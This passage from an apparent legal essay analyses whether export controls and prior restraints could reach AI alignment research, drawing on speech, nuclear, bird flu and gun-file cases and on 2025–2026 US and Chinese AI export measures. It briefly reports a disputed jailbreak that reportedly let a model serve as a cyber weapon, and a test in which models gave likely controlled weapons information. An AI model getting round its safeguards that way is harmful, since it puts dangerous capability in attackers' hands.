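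The appeal court agreed with Corley that computer programs can be speech, and it did not exclude object code. It said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one written in English. But it upheld the order, applying intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted DeCSS for what the program did when run, not for the information it conveyed to programmers. The court gave weight to how quickly harm could follow, since a user with the program could unlock a film with very little further effort or thought.

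Alignment training code is less ready to use than DeCSS, because someone who downloads it still needs a model, a good deal of computing power and a list of topics to suppress. A paper cannot be run at all, so the government could use Corley to defend a control on code much more easily than a control on papers. It could defend a control on ready-to-use censorship software more easily still.

Corley's case also involved no licensing official. A judge issued the order after a trial, under a statute that defined the prohibited tools. The ruling therefore does little to weaken the objection to licensing officials' discretion that succeeded in Bernstein's case.

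### When licensing safeguards apply

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court weakened part of the Bernstein reasoning. Fletcher had said that a licensing scheme for expression needed safeguards whatever its purpose. *Thomas* concerned permits for large gatherings in public parks, and the Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit scheme of this kind does not need the Freedman procedures, though its standards must be clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions.

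The question the Bernstein judges avoided, whether the licensing rules were content-neutral, would therefore matter more today. If the government persuaded a court that an export licence for alignment code was content-neutral, it might not have to decide applications by a short deadline or go to court each time it refused one. It would still have trouble defending a standard as loose as "national security and foreign policy interests". The present export statute would also weaken its case because, like the old one, it exempts most decisions from the usual route for judicial review.

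Another Supreme Court decision, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), makes it harder to call such a rule content-neutral. The town had different rules for political signs, signs about ideas and signs directing people to events. The Court held that a rule is content-based if its wording singles out speech by subject, even if the government's motive is innocent. The judge in Karn's case had relied largely on the government's motive. A control list entry that covered papers on "alignment techniques" would identify them by subject, and the government would have to argue that the entry really described a function. The Court narrowed *Reed* somewhat in 2022, in a case about advertising signs in Austin, Texas, when it held that a rule does not become content-based just because an official has to read a sign to know whether the rule applies.

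### Teaching a skill to a foreign organisation

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the Supreme Court case that comes closest to the problem of passing knowledge to dangerous foreigners. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has listed as terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

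The government defended the statute as a rule about conduct and asked for intermediate scrutiny. The Court refused because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said to the group. They could pass on general knowledge, but could not teach a specific skill or share specialised knowledge. The Court applied a more demanding test but still upheld the statute, by six votes to three. It accepted the judgement of Congress and the executive that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence or make the group seem more legitimate. The government did not have to prove this with hard evidence, because national security decisions often depend on informed predictions.

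The ruling helps the government considerably because it shows that a restriction on teaching can survive a demanding test if judges defer on the facts. But the statute restricted only speech directed to a listed group or co-ordinated with it, so the plaintiffs could still write and say what they liked about the group independently. By analogy, a law against training a named censorship agency's staff would be much easier to defend than a law against publishing the same lesson in a journal, where the agency could also read it.

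### TikTok and foreign adversaries

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government justified the law by arguing that China could use the app to collect data on its roughly 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment question. It applied intermediate scrutiny because preventing data collection was unrelated to the content of videos, and it found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. It therefore upheld the law without ruling on Congress's other reason, which did concern content. A month earlier, the appeals court in Washington had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and concluded that the law passed even that test.

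Both courts gave considerable weight to the political branches' views on threats from China, and a government defending a control on alignment techniques would ask for the same deference. Such a government would struggle more to find a reason unrelated to speech. Congress could object to TikTok's data collection regardless of what people posted, but the harm from an alignment paper comes from a reader learning the method. The Supreme Court also warned that its decision was narrow. It relied on the app's size and a foreign adversary's control over it, and neither applies to a paper that an American researcher puts online.

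## Other attempts to stop publication: bomb design, bird flu and gun files

In three other disputes, officials argued that publication could get people killed, whereas the government never argued that publishing Bernstein's program would cause immediate harm. The disputes concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, a scientific paper on bird flu in 2012, and computer files for printing guns. The dispute over the gun files is still before the American courts.

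### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but nuclear weapons information is secret without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. Data leaves this category only if the government declassifies it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so the Act would cover a bomb design worked out at home by a physicist with no government job, from the moment it existed. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

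The Atomic Energy Act prohibits people from disclosing Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), by contrast, generally stop applying to information once it is openly published. No equivalent law covers alignment methods, although some writers have proposed classifying AI research in a similar way.

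### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case continues. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

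In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a state law that judges had used to shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper. The Court still allowed for prior restraints in exceptional cases, such as when a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops.

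The second decision was the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In one of the majority's several opinions, Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher expect the government to face this standard if it tries to classify AI research.

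The troopship example easily meets Stewart's standard, since an enemy who learns the sailing date can sink the ship that week. Morland's article was a harder case. Warren accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country also needs a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by avoiding some dead ends. He found that this damage would be direct and immediate, which is a very loose use of "immediate". In his legal conclusions he also wrote of the "likelihood" of such an injury, whereas Stewart had required near certainty.

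Warren justified this by arguing that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war.

Warren's reading of "immediate" would help a government defend a control on alignment research, because the harm from an alignment paper would also take time. But the rest of his argument would weaken the government's case. He wrote that people can later overthrow a dictator who imposes censorship, whereas nobody can reverse the loss of human life. On that reasoning, censorship abroad is the kind of harm that does not justify a prior restraint.

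He gave three reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers differently. They covered events at least three years old, the government had not shown that they threatened much more than embarrassment, and no statute specifically prohibited their publication. He called the last difference the most vital, but added that he would have granted the injunction against *The Progressive* even without the Atomic Energy Act.

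### Whether the bomb secret was already out

The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines the right ones. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the manuscript. Warren agreed that the public literature lacked some essential ideas, and he also gave some weight to Morland's skill in assembling the rest. If a court applied the government's argument about combining public facts to alignment research, the government could restrict a survey article while every paper it cited stayed online.

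In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. They had learned that officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports on hydrogen weapons, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine had also published articles that touched on those concepts.

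Warren refused in June 1979. He held that declassifying the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. He thought the press articles were too speculative to matter, since only Morland had described all three concepts accurately and in detail.

The injunction did not prevent publication. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* says the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November. *The H-Bomb Case* says the restraint lasted six months and nineteen days. No appeal court ruled on the injunction, so Warren's decision is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. It shows that a prior restraint on technical information is possible, but it does not bind other courts.

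The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged both sides to settle, warned Warren that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies. Its example was recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources.

### The bird flu paper

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin did similar work. An American biosecurity board at first recommended that journals leave out important details of both studies, then approved full publication in the spring of 2012.

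Fouchier still could not send his revised manuscript to the journal *Science*, according to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. European Union rules restricted exports of dangerous flu viruses and related technical data, and the Dutch government held that submitting the paper was an export. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that officials saw export control as their only way to assess whether someone could misuse the information. An American author would not face quite the same difficulty today, because the EAR's published exclusion covers manuscripts submitted to a journal.

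The European rules also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. They define such research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", as quoted in *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013). Fouchier's side claimed both exemptions. He said his methods were well known and that he wanted to understand how H5N1 becomes transmissible among mammals. But he had also said the study would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which made it easier to describe its aim as practical.

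A Dutch official announced that the basic research exemption did not apply, based on a detailed analysis of the law. Fouchier said he would never apply for an export permit for a scientific manuscript because he did not want to set a precedent (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without a permit. His team applied for one after all on 24 April 2012 (GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research*, 2012). The government granted it three days later, and *Science* published the paper that June.

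Erasmus then sued to establish that the team had never needed a licence. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government, reasoning that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). The judges considered the effect the experimenters wanted to produce rather than what they hoped to learn from it. On that reading, the exemption would cover little experimental science, because researchers routinely try to produce an effect in order to study it.

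Under the same reading, alignment research would be unlikely to qualify as basic research, since training a model to follow a rulebook is clearly a practical goal. The fundamental research exclusion in the EAR avoids this problem because it no longer depends on whether research is basic or applied. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, found that the scope of the basic research exemption was disputed in both the United States and Europe.

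On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling. It decided that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one. It did not decide whether the paper was basic research or whether the government had been wrong to demand a licence. The annulment left no judgment in force that either accepts or rejects the "practical goal" reading.

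After this outcome, a Dutch scientist who applies for a licence under protest may lose the chance to challenge the requirement, and one who refuses to apply risks prosecution. The government could still demand a licence for the next paper, at least if its subject was on the control list, as this virus was.

### The gun files and the State Department

In 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department demanded that the company remove them. It treated posting the files as an export of technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), according to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. The company took the files down, but two years later it sued and asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish during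 the case (*The Right to Share Arms?*).

The trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016) upheld the refusal in a divided decision. A court considering such a request normally asks how likely the plaintiff is to win, but the majority considered only the balance of harm and the public interest. If the judges allowed publication and the government later won, the files would remain on foreign websites "essentially forever", according to a passage from the majority's opinion quoted in *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016). If they refused and the company later won, it could still post the files.

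This argument resembles Warren's comparison of mistakes, but it needs much less evidence. Nearly anything posted online can stay there for good, so a government could use the argument against any publication it described as a threat to national security. When the Fifth Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case before all its judges, the dissenters objected that the majority had relied on a bare assertion of a security interest, and that a court could not properly weigh the public interest without asking whether the restriction was constitutional. The 2016 decision therefore helps a government keep a paper offline during a lawsuit, but it gives later courts no guidance on whether the government should win.

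In 2018 the State Department settled the suit and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July, shortly after the files had reappeared online.

### The 2020 rule on machine-ready files

In January 2020 the federal government moved most non-military firearms from the ITAR to the EAR. The published exclusion would then have removed the company's files from control as soon as the company posted them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an exception, section 734.7(c). Under the eCFR text, software and technology stay controlled, even after someone has posted them on the internet, if they meet three conditions. They must be for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that is on the control list; be in an electronic format, such as G-code, the instructions that direct a machine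 tool; and be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or other machine that uses them to make the firearm or part.

The exception therefore leaves out a great deal of information about guns. An engineer can publish an essay on how the Liberator works, or a book of drawings. It is less clear whether the exception covers a design file that a user must convert before printing, because people may disagree about how much work a file can need and still count as "ready". The State Department faced the same difficulty with Philip Karn's disk.

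Several states challenged the transfer to the EAR, but in *Washington v. U.S. Department of State* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### New Jersey's law and the 2026 ruling

The dispute continued after the settlement because New Jersey had begun to act on its own, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it published the files for New Jersey residents to use. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except registered or licensed manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses the files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

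The company challenged the law, arguing that all computer code is protected speech. It lost on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the appeal court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment covers some code, but not code that only performs a function. She noted that robbing a bank could be a very effective way to teach bank robbery, but the First Amendment would not protect the robbery.

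Krause held that judges must examine the facts about each piece of code:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- its purpose
- what it communicates, if anything

The company's complaint did not give enough of these facts. It listed file types without explaining which ones a printer could use or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but the company declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the files were speech or whether New Jersey's restriction on them satisfied the First Amendment. It also rejected a separate argument that the law was too vague.

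People have drawn opposite lessons from the ruling. The title of an article by lawyers for the gun control group Everytown, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), claims more than the court decided. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find it expressive enough.

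For alignment researchers, the ruling weakens the Sixth Circuit's decision in Peter Junger's case, because Krause rejected both its approach to source code and its comparison with musical scores. She was more comfortable with the withdrawn Bernstein opinion, which she read as resting on evidence that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas. A team suing over its training code in the Third Circuit would need similar evidence, such as testimony that other researchers read the code to check an experiment. Such evidence should not be hard to find, though the team would have more trouble with model weights. A paper in English would not need to pass a test designed for code.

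The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit has created a conflict with the Sixth. They want judges to treat code that communicates something as speech, and to consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They also report that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks and refused temporary relief to another publisher. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows the Court asked New Jersey for a response in September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case. Even if it does, it might settle only the petition's other question, whether the lawsuit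 belonged in Texas.

### How the cases compare with encryption

| Publication | What a reader would get | How harm might follow | What was already public | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code | A program to compile and run | Foreign targets hide their messages | Similar programs on foreign websites | Licence rule relaxed in 2000 |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Design concepts, without the engineering | A country with advanced industry saves time | Some of the concepts, in scattered sources | Under seven months |
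| Bird flu paper | Methods and results for an airborne virus | A skilled laboratory recreates it | The methods, according to Fouchier | Licence granted three days after the application |
| Gun files | Files for a printer or machine tool | One person makes an untraceable gun | Copies downloaded since 2013 | Federal and New Jersey controls continue |

The most durable restriction is the one on gun files, which take the least effort to use. It leaves people free to discuss the same subject in prose, which makes it easier for a government to say that it is regulating a product. The restraint on Morland's article applied to an explanation, and it failed once other people published the same explanation.

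Arguing that the information was already public did little to help the publishers in court. Warren discounted the reports on the library shelves, and the Dutch judges were not persuaded that Fouchier's methods were already well known. Public availability mattered more in practice, since the government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* when the injunction could no longer keep anything secret.

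An alignment paper is most like the hydrogen bomb article in how much work it leaves to the reader, but the harm is less direct and far easier to reverse, and the main methods have been public for years. These cases suggest that a restriction on such papers would be hard to defend and even harder to maintain. A package of training code that a company could run on its own model with a list of forbidden topics would be closer to the gun files. BIS could base a rule for such packages on section 734.7(c) and leave the papers unrestricted.

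## How export controls have been applied to AI models, 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 the Commerce Control List covered the chips that run AI models but had no entry for the models themselves. Since then the US government has written one rule on model weights, which it never enforced, and has ordered one company to keep foreigners from using two of its models. That order lasted 18 days. In October 2026 China began requiring companies to register certain AI exports and proposed banning or licensing some of them. None of these measures targets alignment research, but they show how broadly officials think export law can apply.

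### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with advanced chips and the countries that could buy them, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list.

The entry covered a model's weights if training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and the developer had kept the weights private. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. BIS feared that a powerful model could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks, and assist human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The concern about human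 rights abuses is close to the worry about censorship. But because BIS set the threshold by training computation, 4E091 would not have covered a small model that a government had trained to censor.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, but would have needed a licence to share them privately with one company in India. The entry also did not control training methods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the rule controlled only weights and did not address whether a model as such was "technology".

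On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind it. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), published by Just Security, quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The entry on model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed it. BIS confirmed then that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there are no licensing decisions to show how a control on weights would have worked.

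### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use.

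Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. According to its report, which News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required "an individually-validated license" before any export, including a deemed export, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement binds the company at once. BIS does not have to publish a rule or take comments first, and it usually keeps the letters confidential. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before announcing a wider public restriction. Those letters concerned particular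 Chinese buyers, but this one covered all foreigners.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allows a notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 export control act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

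The first provision fits the order badly because, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, it concerns a defined set of countries. The order covered nationals of every country, so Anthropic needed the same licence to serve a lawyer in Toronto as to serve an intelligence officer in Beijing.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its own foreign employees lost access too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the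 problem that worried the government.

That problem was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein relays the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and repair the flaws in it. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

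Whoever was right about the jailbreak, the officials complained that a model did not refuse reliably enough. Alignment research helps developers correct that kind of failure, so a government that acts on this complaint has some reason to want the research published.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the evidence behind the order, and asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard and followed the statute's consultation process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

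The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Access returned on 1 July.

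Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. If BIS sent a similar letter today, the company might be able to block only foreign nationals, which would give Americans less reason to object than they had in June.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers it controls. A user in another country sends a question and receives text in return, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. Export controls apply to this exchange only if something controlled leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, and lawyers disagreed about whether anything does.

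The Harvard essay argues that chatting with Fable 5 does not involve a deemed export, because the deemed export rule covers a "release" of technology or source code and the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. The exemption for object code supports the same conclusion, because it applies even though a determined engineer could reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program.

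BIS had also told companies that letting foreign customers use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions that say this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Its supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked this power. A court might give little weight to a bill that only one chamber had passed, but BIS would find it harder to explain away its own published opinions.

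The November rule on remote computing power was more conventional. BIS applied the licence requirement mainly to the chips going into the data centres, so it did not need to argue that logging in to a distant computer is an export.

Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access to the answers begins to resemble access to the technology. But because distillation requires so many questions, the argument supports limits on suspicious accounts much better than it supports a ban on every foreign user, most of whom ask for help with ordinary tasks such as emails and spreadsheets.

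Under a second theory, each answer the model gives is the export. Rozenshtein notes that the EAR's definition of "technology" arguably covers an answer that would help someone build a controlled cyber weapon. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of models from four leading US developers, which the Law Reform Institute ran with an expert on the military export rules. The testers used only straightforward requests, and every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of weapon. They did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. The article concludes that the developer would be the exporter, even if a user had tricked the model, because civil liability under the export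 rules does not depend on intent.

However, the theory does not match Lutnick's letter. He named two models but did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items those answers might help someone build. As Rozenshtein suggests, the government would have to argue that only a complete ban would work because the safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. That argument depends on the facts about the jailbreak, which the two sides disputed.

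The government's position had some support. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a basis for finding a military-intelligence risk. According to the Harvard essay, Congress also appears to have accepted that BIS may define "export" to include deemed exports, although the word would not ordinarily cover a conversation in California. A narrower order that required a licence only for military-intelligence users in the countries named in section 744.22 would have been easier to defend.

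### The defences that no court has ruled on

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion because so many people were using Fable 5. This argument is weak on its own because the public could use the model but could not obtain its weights. It is more effective as an answer to Commerce's theory that using Fable 5 releases its technology. If that theory is right, Anthropic had already released the technology to anyone who signed up, which looks much like publication. Otherwise, there was no export to license.

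Commerce could reply that the material did not count as published, because the company's terms of service restrict what users may do with it. The exclusion would not have helped with Mythos 5 in any case, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. It would not cover individual answers either. Just Security's article on outputs argues that a reply written for one user is not published merely because anyone could have asked the question.

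Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to set the order aside and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), is that the government exceeded its powers under the export control act and the emergency powers statute.

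Legion also argued that the order interfered with "informational materials", which the emergency statute protects. Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code extends this protection to BIS's controls, although the Harvard essay treats the EAR as lacking it. Legion could therefore have made the argument under either law, but it would still have had to show that a running model, or the text it produces on request, is the same kind of thing as a book or a film.

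A week after Legion sued, Lutnick lifted the controls and the company could use its model again. Judges usually dismiss a case as moot when there is nothing left to remedy, though they sometimes continue if the government seems likely to repeat what it did. No ruling on Legion's claims has come to light. HSF Kramer advises businesses in Anthropic's position that co-operation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is probably sound advice for a company losing customers every day, but co-operation leaves BIS's reading of its own powers untested in court.

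The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had opposed the encryption rules in the 1990s, criticized the order on free speech grounds. Under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", EFF argued that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It also objected that the government had acted without clear and fair standards and had left models with similar hacking abilities uncontrolled.

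The comparison is only partly convincing. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his own program so that other cryptographers could read it, whereas Anthropic kept its weights secret and sold use of the model to customers who wanted a working tool. Judge Nelson, who dissented in Bernstein's case, saw encryption software as a tool too. Under the test the Third Circuit adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to show what its model communicated, and to whom.

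Bernstein's objection to official discretion is the part of his case that applies best here. Lutnick's letter set out no criteria for granting a licence and no deadline for Commerce's decision. EFF also suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models. If a judge had found that motive, the judge could have struck down the order as retaliation for the company's views without deciding whether an AI model is speech.

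### China's register and draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public had until 15 November to comment. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, the announcement also requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register the export first, even if it was already under way.

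A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The announcement does not require the exporter to wait for approval.

The rule about foreign control came after the attempted sale of Manus, an AI agent. Its Chinese developers moved their headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta. *China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026 and connects the new catalogue to that episode.

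The draft sorts AI technologies partly by the data that went into them and partly by size, performance and use. "Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data security law, of which core data is the more sensitive. The main conditions that Rong and the ministry describe are these:

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Trained on China's core data | Export banned |
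| Large model | Trained on China's important data | Licence required |
| Core technology of a large model | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable | Licence required |
| AI agent | High performance, for example reliably dividing a task into 20 or more steps | Licence required |
| AI agent | High performance, and mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Export banned |
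| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | None given | Export banned |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | None given | Licence required |

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the one BIS chose for 4E091. The ranking test is stranger, because a model could need a licence one month and not the next if a competitor overtakes it.

Alignment methods do not appear in the announcement, the ministry's explanations of it or Rong's account of the detailed entries, but they could still count as "core technology". Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 2 trillion parameters to avoid political subjects and wants to teach a foreign government its unpublished method. The company would need a licence if the method counts as part of the model's core technology. The draft could therefore restrict the spread of censorship know-how from China, although Chinese officials give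 no sign of wanting that and could grant the licence.

China took the opposite position from Lutnick on hosted models. *Commerce Ministry Explains Revisions to the Technology Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use its model through an API, an app or a website is not exporting the model. If it installs a restricted model on computers abroad, it is exporting the model, though it can expect an automatic licence if it owns the computers. This is roughly the distinction that Lutnick's critics say American law already makes.

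The announcement exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. For most published alignment research, this has the same effect as the American published exclusion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is probably capable enough to meet the ranking test, but Rong expects the rules to have no real effect on it because the company has posted the full weights under a permissive licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is above the size limit and is not exempt, because it is closed.

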